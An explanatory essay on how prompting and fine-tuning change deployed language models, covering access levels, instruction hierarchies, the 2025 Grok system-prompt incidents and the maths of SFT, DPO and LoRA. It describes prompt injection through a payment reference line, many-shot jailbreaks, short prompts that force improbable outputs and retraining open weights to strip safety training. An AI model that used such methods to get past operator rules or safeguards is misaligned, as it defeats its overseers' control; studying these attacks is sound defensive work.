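# Prompting, Fine-Tuning and Adversarial Manipulation: How Outside Parties Shape Deployed AI Models

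## The parts of a deployed model that outsiders can reach

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its maker trains it on a large body of writing, which sets the values of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the program turns an input into an output. Most people use the model through a website or programming interface (API) that the maker runs, without direct access to the weights. Some makers instead publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. Such models are called open-weight.

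People who had no part in building a model can change how it behaves after release. They can write its input text, which is prompting, or train it further, which is fine-tuning. Businesses routinely do both for ordinary purposes such as setting tone and house style, and attackers use the same methods to get around the maker's rules. A lever is any means an outside party uses to change a deployed model's behaviour.

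A deployed model involves four kinds of party. The provider serves the model or has released its weights. The operator is a business or developer that builds a product on the model and writes standing instructions for it. The user talks to the finished product. A third party takes no direct part in the session but wrote text that the model processes, such as a web page. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, uses the term "developers" for what Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls "operators". A role depends on what someone does in a conversation, so a programmer testing her own app is both operator and user.

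### One request to a bank's assistant

Suppose a bank uses a provider's model to run the customer assistant on its website, and a customer asks why her payment to a garden centre did not go through.

The model's weights are set before the bank's customer types anything, and they determine much of the answer's character. Providers train their models to follow the provider's own rules. Anthropic published a "constitution" for Claude in January 2026, and during training Claude critiques and revises its own responses against those principles (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI trains its models to follow the *Model Spec* but acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match it. The bank can change the weights only if the provider sells hosted fine-tuning, which is further training that the bank orders without receiving the weights. Neither the bank nor its customer can read the weights.

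Nearly everything else reaches the model as text. The context is all the text the model processes before producing its next word. It starts with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the provider, the operator or both. OpenAI may insert its own messages here, and operators may not know about them. The bank then instructs the model to be polite, discuss only the bank's products and give no investment advice. The provider can read these instructions because they pass through its servers. The customer typically cannot, and Anthropic tells Claude to assume that she may be unable to see them. OpenAI also keeps a small set of hard rules that neither operators nor users may override.

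The customer's question comes next. She writes it, but the bank's software labels it as a user's message, and both the bank and the provider can read it. OpenAI lets operators submit any sequence of messages, including "assistant" replies that no model generated. Nothing in the model's input can confirm whether a separate customer exists.

To answer her, the bank's software fetches the transaction record and a page of the fee schedule and pastes both into the assistant's context. The bank wrote the fee schedule, but the record includes the payee's trading name and perhaps a reference line, so a few of the garden centre's words enter a conversation it cannot see. OpenAI gives fetched text of this kind no authority by default. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to treat instructions inside a shared email as information about the email, and to follow instructions from the operator and user. However,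 models only learn this ranking through training. The system converts every message into one long run of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a standard model has no built-in barrier between the bank's tokens and the garden centre's.

From that run of tokens the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The notation for this is

p(output | context; weights)

or in words, the probability of a particular output, given this context, for a model with these weights. An output of several tokens has a probability that is a product, with one factor per token, and each factor takes account of the tokens already produced:

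p(output | context; weights) = p(token 1 | context; weights) × p(token 2 | context, token 1; weights) × …

If "declined" has probability 0.6 as the first token, and "because" has probability 0.5 as the token after "declined", an answer opens with "declined because" 30% of the time.

A small program outside the model draws, or samples, a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The provider controls this program and may let the operator adjust a few settings, such as how strongly to favour the most likely tokens or how long an answer can be. The bank's customer can't change any settings, and she sees the sampled words but not their probabilities. Some models also generate a hidden chain of thought, in which they work through the problem before answering. OpenAI withholds it from operators and users, though they may get a summary.

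The assistant may also need to act, for example by looking up the card's status or unblocking it. The bank decides which tools (programs the model can call) are available and describes them in the context. To use a tool, the model writes a message addressed to it. Software outside the model runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there until it marks its turn as finished. Whoever controls a tool's output can therefore add text to the context. If the tool is a web search, that could be anyone with a web page. Tool calls can also have irreversible effects, such as OpenAI's examples of a sent email and a deleted file.

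Classifiers are separate models that screen inputs or outputs and can block them. The provider trains and configures its own, the bank may add others, and the customer notices one only when she gets no answer. The provider can also log what passes through its interface, and the bank can log what passes through its website. The customer has the conversation in her own chat window, and the garden centre has no record of it.

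If the bank downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on its own machines, it could read and change every part just described, including the weights and the sampling program, and the provider would see none of it.

### Two routes into the model

Outsiders can change two terms in the notation, the context and the weights. Prompting changes only the context, so its effect lasts as long as the text stays there. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the change applies to every context anyone gives that version of the model.

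Ohm (2024), in *Focusing on Fine-Tuning*, counts four pathways where this scheme has two. He adds pretraining, the first and largest round of training, and the filtering of inputs and outputs. This scheme omits pretraining because Ohm puts its cost at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, which only the richest companies and states can afford. Filtering is a fairer objection, because a classifier can change what the customer receives without altering p(output | context; weights). Tools and sampling settings can do the same. The claim that there are two routes therefore applies only to the model, not to the system around it. That system also matters, but when a provider hosts the model, outsiders can mostly use only the controls the provider chose to expose.

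It is tempting to list manipulation as a further route. It isn't one. A customer who words her message so as to get past the rules is writing context, and so is a payee who hides an instruction in a reference line. A business that orders fine-tuning on harmful examples is changing weights. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts attacks on machine-learning systems by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The capabilities that NIST lists in a presentation are control over the training set, over the model, over the source code, and query access. Query access is the context route. Control of the training set or the model leads to the weights, and control of the source code belongs to the surrounding machinery. (Someone who broke into the provider's servers could alter anything, but that is ordinary computer crime.)

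Whether a use of either route is hostile depends on who did it and whether they had permission. A bank that puts "Refund this customer" in the system prompt is making a business decision, but the same words are an attack when a payee puts them in a reference line. The notation does not record authorship. The labels for "operator" and "user" reach the model as more tokens in the same context, which partly explains why it is hard to build a defence that tells the two cases apart.

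### Black, grey and white boxes

Security testers have long classified access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, and AI researchers borrowed the terms. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines them for auditors. Black-box access lets someone design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as the probabilities used in sampling or some of the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer). White-box access covers the whole system, including the weights and the gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would change the result.

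"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" introduces two terms for the access auditors can have. With "de facto white-box" access, an auditor can run any process on the system indirectly but cannot copy the weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, training data and the findings of internal tests.

Authors agree on the two ends of this scale and disagree about fine-tuning. The table below compares the 2024 scheme with the one that Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Casper is an author of both papers. A loss function, in the fourth row, is the formula that scores a model's errors during training.

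| What the outsider may do | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Submit inputs and observe outputs | Black-box | Black-box |
| View token probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Fine-tune on data of their own | White-box or de facto white-box | Grey-box |
| Fine-tune with a loss function of their own | White-box or de facto white-box (no separate entry) | White-box |
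| Use gradients | White-box or de facto white-box | White-box |
| Copy the weights | White-box only | No separate entry |

The two schemes differ less than they seem to. Casper and colleagues describe de facto white-box access as a very light shade of grey, so even their scheme allows fine-tuning by someone who doesn't hold the weights. Charnock and colleagues are not quite consistent, because they introduce white-box access with the older definition, which includes the ability to fine-tune, but then classify fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. The real difference is between kinds of fine-tuning. A customer of a hosted model can upload examples and get back an altered model behind the same interface, without ever seeing the weights. That customer has a lot of power to change the model but very little to inspect it, a combination that doesn't fit well on a single scale from black-box to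 white-box.

"Black-box" has its own troubles. The bank and its customer both count as having black-box access, although only the bank can write the system prompt. Charnock and colleagues also put under black-box access the right to query a "helpful-only" model, one without training against harmful answers, and the right to switch the classifiers off, neither of which an ordinary customer gets. (Whether black-box testing is enough for an audit is a separate dispute.)

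It may be better to drop the single scale and ask, as Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) do in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, which part of the model someone can reach, what they may do with it, and which group they belong to. They worry that describing access as a spectrum from closed to open suggests that the possible uses grow in step with access, and they point out that access to one part can leak information about another. They also call the existing taxonomies provisional, which seems right given how much two papers with a shared author can differ when written two years apart.

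### Structured access

The bank uses a model without possessing it, which is an example of structured access, a term introduced in *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). Under structured access, people can use a model in certain ways but cannot inspect or copy the file that contains its weights.

A developer needs two sets of controls to limit how outsiders use a model. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. They can be built into the software or take the form of procedures, such as vetting customers and closing the accounts of those who break the rules. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from altering the system, or building their own version of it, to escape the use controls. Use controls do little without them, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove any safety features its developer trained in.

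Shevlane doubts that a developer can get the same protection by publishing most of a system and holding back a piece. Microsoft researchers feared that their chatbot, DialoGPT, would produce offensive outputs, so they released the model without the last bit of code needed to produce text. Users then either got no text or found substitute code online and had the full system. Developers also can't take back information they have published, whereas the host of a model can withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

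Shevlane's example of the arrangement working well uses GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text model. An operator who wants a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions can place each user's question in a template after a few sample exchanges, in the last of which the chatbot declines a question about American politics. The operator hopes the model will generalise from these samples. OpenAI can monitor the prompts sent through its interface and could notice if the operator let the chatbot discuss other subjects. Shevlane also expected developers to let outsiders fine-tune a model without handing it over, and to vet each proposed change, which broadly describes hosted fine-tuning. The obvious objection, which he addresses, is that the developer decides who gets access.

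### Five questions to ask of any lever

Because we learn so little from the colours, it helps to ask the same questions about each lever. Ohm similarly compared his four pathways by timing, purpose, cost, who can use them and what they produce. His list suits a lawmaker deciding where to intervene, but it omits what a lever reveals about the model and who might notice its use, which both matter when some outsiders are hostile.

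1. What must a party hold? It could be an account, a fine-tuning contract or the weights themselves. The garden centre needed only a reference line that the bank's software would fetch.
2. What changes? It may be the context, the weights, or a setting in the machinery around the model.
3. For whom does it change, and for how long? The customer's message affects her own conversation. The bank's system prompt affects all its customers until the bank edits it, and a fine-tuned version affects everyone it serves until somebody retires it.
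4. What does the lever reveal? An answer may expose the bank's hidden instructions, an ability that the model does not normally show, or facts about the weights.
5. Who can detect the change, and who can reverse it? A provider that hosts the model can search its logs, close an account or withdraw a fine-tuned version. It can do none of this to a copy on someone else's computer.

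## Prompting: steering a model whose weights stay fixed

The bank steers its assistant with a few paragraphs of ordinary text. Prompting is the method available to most people, and theorists and experimenters have tried to work out how much it can change a model's behavior.

### How text moves the probabilities

Most language models are transformers, in which tokens influence one another through a step called attention. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It scores the token's query against the keys of the tokens up to that point, converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. The model repeats this in each of many layers, with other calculations in between, and uses the numbers at the last position to compute the probabilities for the next token. The matrices that produce queries,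 keys and values are weights, so prompting does not change them. But the shares depend on the text, so adding a sentence to the context changes what goes into the average.

An instruction such as "answer in one sentence" works partly because short answers tended to follow such requests in the training text, and partly because providers train their models further to follow instructions. A role ("you are a patient bank clerk") makes the model more likely to write like such a clerk, but it can't supply a clerk's knowledge if the weights lack it. A bank using the model can also paste a few past questions with good replies into the prompt, and the model will tend to answer new questions in a similar way. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, and they call the model's ability to pick up a task this way in-context learning.

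Asking a model to reason step by step works a bit differently, because the model writes the useful text itself. An assistant that has to state the total charge on a foreign payment immediately must work out the figure within a token or two. If it first writes that 2% of £50 is £1, that line becomes part of the context and makes the correct total more likely to follow.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, explain in-context learning by treating the model as a Bayesian predictor. A model that learns to predict text from many kinds of source has to infer, from the text so far, which kind it is dealing with. If we call each kind a task, Bayes' rule gives

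P(task | text so far) ∝ P(text so far | task) × P(task)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and P(task) reflects how common the task was in training. The model's prediction is an average over tasks, weighted by these probabilities. On this account a prompt is evidence about the task.

A prompt's effect ends with the context because the model keeps nothing from it afterwards. The model computes its intermediate numbers afresh from the text it receives, so a new conversation without the prompt starts from the same place as before. Some products appear to remember earlier conversations, but if the software saves notes and pastes them into later contexts, that is still prompting. Training on the same examples would store the effect in the weights instead.

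### A toy example with odds

To use invented numbers, suppose a model answers a plain question in rhyme 1% of the time, and each demonstration of a rhymed answer triples the odds that it will rhyme. An event with probability p has odds of p / (1 − p). The odds of a rhymed answer therefore start at 1 to 99 and are 3ⁿ to 99 after n demonstrations.

| Demonstrations in the context | Odds of a rhymed answer | Probability |
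|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 : 99 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 : 99 | 8% |
| 3 | 27 : 99 | 21% |
| 4 | 81 : 99 | 45% |
| 5 | 243 : 99 | 71% |
| 6 | 729 : 99 | 88% |

In Bayesian terms, each demonstration is three times as likely if the task is "answer in rhyme" as if it isn't. Each one therefore triples the odds of that task, but the probability barely moves at first and then climbs steeply. Someone who tried only two demonstrations might conclude that the method doesn't work, when five would be enough. Some jailbreaks exploit this accumulation with a very long run of examples. Deleting the demonstrations returns the probability to 1%.

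Real models depart from this in several ways. The factor of three won't stay constant, because a fifth demonstration that nearly copies the fourth adds little information. The starting odds also have to be above zero, because tripling zero gives zero. Genewein and colleagues make this point about tasks that differ substantially from everything in training. They also list reasons why a large model may fall short of the Bayesian ideal, including limited training data and inputs unlike any in that data.

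Even an ideal Bayesian predictor has limits, which Genewein and colleagues demonstrated with coin flips. They trained small networks on sequences of 100 flips, each sequence from a coin whose chance of heads could lie anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood. The ideal prediction for the next flip is then

P(heads) = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

Suppose we want the network to act as if its coin lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt of eight flips with one head gives the correct prediction of 2/10, and a longer prompt with a similar proportion of heads keeps the prediction steady. Now suppose we want the network to act as if it had a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, without knowing which. A prompt of three heads and three tails gives the correct 50% for the next flip. But if that flip comes up heads, the formula gives 5/9, or 56%, for the following one, while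 someone who knew about the two possible coins would say 68%. The prompt has made the network more confident that the coin is fair, although neither possible coin is. Changing the weights can produce the desired behavior exactly, but no prompt can.

How much this matters for a bank is unclear. A large language model can presumably follow a conditional instruction, which a network trained on coin flips can't. Genewein and colleagues also concede that it is hard to tell what is new to a model trained on so much text.

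### What ten tokens can force

Control engineers study which states of a machine an operator can reach with a given set of inputs. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *What's the Magic Word?* (2023). An output is reachable from a piece of text if some prompt makes the model produce it. In their experiments, they searched for prompts of at most ten tokens, placed before the text, and checked only one token of output. They assumed that the sampling program always picks the most likely token.

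They tested three models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b (the numbers give the size in billions of weights), on short passages from Wikipedia. Over 97% of the time, they found a prompt that made the model produce the word that came next in the passage. This is the least surprising result, because a decent model often rates the real next word highly anyway. When the target was any of the 75 tokens the model rated most likely, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. When they drew the target from the model's whole ranking of tokens, the success rate for Falcon-7b fell to 46%.

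These percentages are minimums, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. Bhargava and colleagues made some of the least likely tokens the most likely with four or fewer prompt tokens, and a token's initial rank barely predicted the length of the prompt needed. So a provider can't assume an output is unreachable because it is improbable under ordinary prompts.

They also proved a limit for a single attention layer. The text and the prompt each contribute to the layer's output. If the text's contribution is off target by more than k × γ, no prompt of k tokens can correct it. The factor γ depends on the weights, the text and the size of the vectors that represent tokens. Doubling the number of prompt tokens doubles this limit. Whole models stack many such layers, so the theorem doesn't directly determine what they can or can't output.

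Controlling a whole answer is also much harder than forcing one word, and controlling the answers to many different questions is harder still. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, use a counting argument to explain why. If the vocabulary has three tokens and questions and answers are one token long, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to assign an answer to each question. There are only three possible one-token prompts, so they can produce at most three of the 27 assignments. Longer prompts make more assignments available, but the total number of assignments also grows as questions and answers get longer.

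Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove more general results of this kind for prompts made of real tokens. They define a task as a set of questions with desired answers, require one prompt to work for every question, and let the prompt's length grow only moderately with the answers. They show that for some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can be prompted this way to produce every possible set of answers. If a model fails at a long task without a prompt, adding a very short one will probably not make it succeed. A prompt much longer than the task tends to outweigh the question, so that the model gives the same answer to every question with the same length and last token. That must be an extreme case, since commercial assistants run on long system prompts and still give different customers different answers.

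Finding the best prompt is also NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. This is a worst-case result, and its proof uses transformers built to encode logic puzzles. Bhargava and colleagues still found prompts that worked most of the time.

Another of their theorems implies that, roughly speaking, a prompt should be tested on more sample questions than it has tokens if its success is to carry over to new ones. An operator who refines a 500-token system prompt against twenty sample questions has no guarantee that it will work as well on others.

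### What a prefix cannot change

*Prefix-Tuning* (2021) introduced a stronger method related to prompting. The developer trains lists of numbers, rather than choosing words, and inserts them at the start of every layer while the model's weights stay fixed. A customer with only a chat window can't do this. But any text prompt has an equivalent prefix, so the limits of prefixes also apply to text in the same position.

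Petrov and colleagues worked out what a prefix does inside one attention layer. If the prefix takes a share a of a token's attention, then

new share for each other token = (1 − a) × old share

output = a × prefix's value + (1 − a) × old output

Suppose a position in the customer's question gives 60% of its attention to "payment" and 40% to "declined". A prefix that takes half of the attention leaves them with 30% and 20%, so the ratio is still 3 to 2. The prefix adds its own contribution to the output but doesn't change the relative attention given to parts of the question. Fine-tuning can change it because it alters the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

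The experiments used very small transformers. One had a single layer and had learned to sort digits in ascending order. Fine-tuning all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, while a prefix gave 0%. Another model had trained on four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one, adding two) with nothing to indicate which was wanted, so it did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to at least 90%. In a deeper model, a prefix could combine two known skills, sorting upwards and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. A prefix reached 1% on a task that required counting repeated digits, which the model had never learned.

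These experiments suggest that a prompt selects or combines what training put in the weights. If so, a prompt that brings out a behaviour is evidence that the weights already held most of what the behaviour required. Petrov and colleagues likewise concluded from successful jailbreaks that safety training had masked unwanted skills rather than removing them.

But the proof is exact for only one layer. In the next layer, a prefix can shift the attention pattern to some degree. The proof covers prompts placed before the content and may not apply to text placed after it. In a chat, the bank's system prompt comes first and the customer's message follows, so the result applies more clearly to the bank's prompt than to the customer's message. Petrov and colleagues also acknowledged that they had mostly studied toy problems. In their first version, they wrote that prefixes were "strictly less expressive"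 than fine-tuning and that prompts "cannot" teach new tasks. In the April 2024 revision, they changed "strictly" to "potentially" and "cannot" to "may not be able to".

*Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (2024), a later paper by the same three researchers, seems to point the other way. According to the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), it shows that a suitable prefix can make a transformer, even one with a single attention head, approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) got a comparable result, for a broad class of smooth functions, from a single-layer attention network with random, untrained weights.

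The two sets of results are compatible. Yu and colleagues group the 2024 result with others about transformers designed for the purpose, and Hsu and Lai use vectors like those produced by training, which no one can type. In effect, the vectors encode the function and the network decodes it. Neither result means that someone could give a commercial model an arbitrary new skill by typing a prompt.

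*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) raises a more direct objection. It found that prefixes change attention patterns significantly in large, deep models yet still perform poorly there, so frozen attention can't be the explanation. It attributes the poor performance to the share a in the second formula. A prefix that is long relative to the input takes a large share and leaves too little for the input, while a short prefix in front of a long input has little effect. Consistent with this, *Prefix-Tuning* had already reported that performance rose with prefix length up to a threshold (200 for summaries, 10 for turning tables into text) and then fell slightly. Yu and colleagues found a similar trade-off for text prompts using a different approach, so the length problem seems better supported than the claim about new tasks. The result of the sorting experiment is still valid,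 but it is very hard to say which tasks are the equivalent of sorting in descending order for a model trained on much of the internet.

### System prompts and the instruction hierarchy

Providers train their models to rank the sources of instructions and to follow the higher-ranked source when two instructions conflict. This ranking is called an instruction hierarchy, and *IH-Benchmark* (2026) credits Wallace and colleagues (2024) with formalising it. Given such a ranking, jailbreaks, prompt injection and the extraction of hidden system prompts can be seen as versions of one failure, in which a lower-ranked source gets the model to act against a higher-ranked one.

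OpenAI and Anthropic include their rules for fetched text in such rankings, and OpenAI also ranks operators above users. The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. If the bank's prompt has no instruction about language, a customer who asks for French should get French.

It is hard to test whether models respect the ranking, because a model that breaks a system instruction may have followed the user instead, or may be bad at what the instruction asked for. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) runs each case twice, first with the higher-ranked instruction alone and then with a contradictory lower-ranked one added, across six languages and 78,894 cases in total. The drop between the two runs shows how much the conflict reduces compliance.

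*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tests 41 conflicts between a system instruction and a user instruction on matters such as output language, formatting and tone. As a control, it also puts both instructions in the user's message to measure how often the model follows each one when neither outranks the other. To take invented figures, if a model follows an instruction 40% of the time in the control and 85% of the time when it is in the system prompt, moving it there has added 45 percentage points.

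That is the gain for the best of the eight models tested, Google's Gemma-4-31B. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b gained 0.20 and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B gained 0.19. Two models showed no real effect. The other three, two of Meta's Llama models (−0.29 and −0.26) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B (−0.15), followed the system instruction *less* often than expected from the control. When the user's message imitated a jailbreak, the two Llamas almost stopped following the system prompt, while the models with a positive effect had no comparable drop.

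An operator who assumes that the system prompt always takes precedence could therefore be badly wrong, depending on the model. Gemma 4 and gpt-oss are newer than Qwen2.5, so training may be getting better at making models prioritize the system prompt, but eight models are too few to be sure. The conflicts were about style and format, so models might treat safety rules differently.

The wording of instructions also matters. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) tests each combination of weak and strong system and user instructions, and reports that their strength affects how easily a user can hijack a language-detection task. It builds on IHEval, a 2025 test by Zhang and colleagues that also covers conflicting instructions in conversation history and tool outputs. *IH-Benchmark* objects that IHEval supplies the tool calls and their results in advance, whereas a working agent chooses its own tools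 and acts on the results. A good score on IHEval may therefore not carry over to working agents.

### Grok in May and July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI runs a bot called Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. xAI built the model, so it isn't an outside party, but the public could watch what happened when a small amount of text in the model's prompt changed.

In May 2025, Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the statement quoted by IT-Online. The person who made it had bypassed the company's review process, and xAI didn't name them. By 16 May the company had published its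 account and promised to post its system prompts on GitHub. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI also announced further checks on prompt changes and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

In a worse incident on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's timeline, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July began feeding the bot a set of old instructions about how to interpret users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot. xAI then removed the old code and published the new system prompt. In the apology quoted by KOST 103.5's *Musk's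 Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" and that the instructions had made Grok susceptible to extremist views in existing posts on X. So the operator's text changed how the model handled text from third parties, and the two together led to the antisemitic posts.

All of this is xAI's own account, and the company had an interest in blaming a faulty update rather than the model. Musk undercut that account in a post of 12 July, which Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces. He said he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour with the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the foundation model. He was also promoting the next model. His statement fits the view that a prompt selects among behaviours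 already in the weights. Old instructions could bring out the antisemitic persona, and removing them could stop the outburst, but neither step changed what the model had learned that made the persona possible.

xAI went on using the prompt for repairs anyway. Willison (2025) describes changes of 15 July to Grok 4, the version that had just replaced the one in the incident. When someone asked its surname, it searched the web and could come back with the "MechaHitler" meme. When someone asked what it thought, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. The company edited the system prompt, and the most relevant new line told the model to base its responses on independent analysis. Anyone could read the edit on GitHub, though readers had to trust that the bot was running the published text.

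## Fine-tuning: changing the weights through further training

Fine-tuning can produce some behaviours that no prompt can, and it doesn't take up part of every request.

### A hosted job from upload to answer

Suppose the bank wants replies in its house style without a page of instructions. Its staff collect 2,000 past questions, write an ideal reply to each, and upload the file to the provider. The provider checks the format and may screen the examples for material that breaks its rules. Its software then runs through the file one or more times, adjusting a copy of the model's weights. The provider may test the altered copy for harmful behaviour, and if it passes, the bank receives a new model name to put in its requests. Only the bank's account can use that name, and the altered weights stay on the provider's servers.

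The bank also learns little about the training itself. For the experiments in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service and left the settings to the service. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that OpenAI gives no details of its procedure.

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model chooses the training formula and which parts of the model to change. They can save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training and return to an earlier one if the model gets worse. Nobody screens their data or can retire the resulting model, but they do need hardware. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, used eight H100s, which are data-centre processors, to train all 32 billion weights of a model. With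 LoRA, a less demanding method explained below, they adapted the same model on a single processor.

### What the training minimises

Supervised fine-tuning, the most common kind, teaches the model to imitate the replies in the file. The training software scores the model with a loss, which is lower when the model gives the desired reply a higher probability. For a reply of T tokens,

loss = −(1/T) × [log P(token 1 | question) + log P(token 2 | question, token 1) + …]

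and the loss for the whole file is the average over its replies. Take the reply "declined because" from earlier, whose two tokens had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. Its loss is 0.60, using natural logarithms. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.8, the loss falls to 0.16. To get there, the software computes how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

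This formula covers only the questions in the file, so a model that has learned only the bank's house style can have the same loss as one that has also learned something else.

Preference fine-tuning uses pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. A popular version is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(β × [change in log P(preferred) − change in log P(rejected)])

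where each change is measured from the original model and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Before training both changes are zero, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one. The bracket is then log 4, and with β = 1 the loss drops to 0.22. With β = 0.1 the same shift lowers it only to 0.63, and the ratio between the two replies would have to change by a factor of about a million, instead of four, to reach 0.22. A large β therefore keeps the model closer to where it started.

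In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies questions and a grader, which can be a program or another model. The model being trained writes answers, the grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This suits tasks whose answers are easier to check than to write, such as adding up the charges on an account.

### LoRA in numbers

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to some of the model's matrices:

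W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

W₀ is the original matrix, r is the rank, and α is a number that scales the addition. Suppose W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 parameters. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 131,072 parameters, 0.78% of the number in W₀. At rank 1 they would hold 8,192.

The product B × A has the same dimensions as W₀ but is much less flexible. A compresses the 4,096 input numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096, so B × A can respond to only 16 features of the input.

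Because W₀ doesn't change, anyone who has the files can recover the original model by removing the adapter (the trained B and A). Nief and colleagues even switched adapters on for some tokens of a prompt and off for others. A provider could keep one base model in memory and attach each customer's adapter as requests arrive, although OpenAI doesn't disclose whether it does this.

Drake and Eberstadt cite earlier work on code and mathematics in which low-rank LoRA learned the new task less well than full fine-tuning but preserved more of what the model could already do. This makes LoRA, which also takes less compute, seem like the more cautious choice, though the experiments on side effects below complicate that conclusion.

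### The same data in the prompt and in the weights

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model learns more from a set of documents by training on them or by reading them in its context. The experiments mainly used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. One dataset, from earlier work by Berglund and colleagues, describes fictional celebrities. Some descriptions appear only after the name, as in a statement that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. In the test, the model sees the description and must pick the name from four options.

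With the whole dataset in its context, the model was right almost every time. After ordinary fine-tuning it was almost never right, because it tended to choose names that had come last in its training sentences. The supervised loss may explain the difference. Minimizing it raises the probability of the film given the name, but the loss has no term for the name given the film, whereas a model with the sentence in its context can use it in either direction.

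Context also won on simple logical deductions between made-up terms. Its lead shrank on a larger body of invented facts about 110 categories, where fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because related facts offered another way to the answer. When training had included only one fact about a category, both methods struggled. (For the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in the context, since longer contexts caused interference.)

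They also closed most of the gap by having a model read the training data in context and write out rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, which they added to the training file. Fine-tuning on the larger file matched or beat giving the model the original data in context on many of the tests. This suggests the earlier failure came from what the file left unstated, since the weights could store the reversed facts when the file included them.

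Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found a different ranking on another task. They generated strings of tokens from artificial grammars, which no model could have seen before, and gave the same strings to 18 open models either as training data or as a prompt. Raw probabilities aren't comparable between a fine-tuned model and a prompted one, so they checked whether each gave grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning did better on new strings from the same grammar, and the two methods tied on strings from other grammars. Prompting was also less dependable, since its success varied between models and with the tokens used to write the strings, even when the grammar stayed the same.

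Both results seem believable to me as descriptions of their own tasks, and neither transfers cleanly to a bank.

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether a model can absorb a pattern, while Lampinen and colleagues tested whether it can use a fact in a new way. Fine-tuning should suit a bank that wants every reply in the same format, because that task is closer to absorbing a pattern. If the assistant has to answer questions from a fee schedule, pasting the schedule into the context looks safer, and the bank can replace the schedule when the fees change.

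### Cost, persistence and reliability

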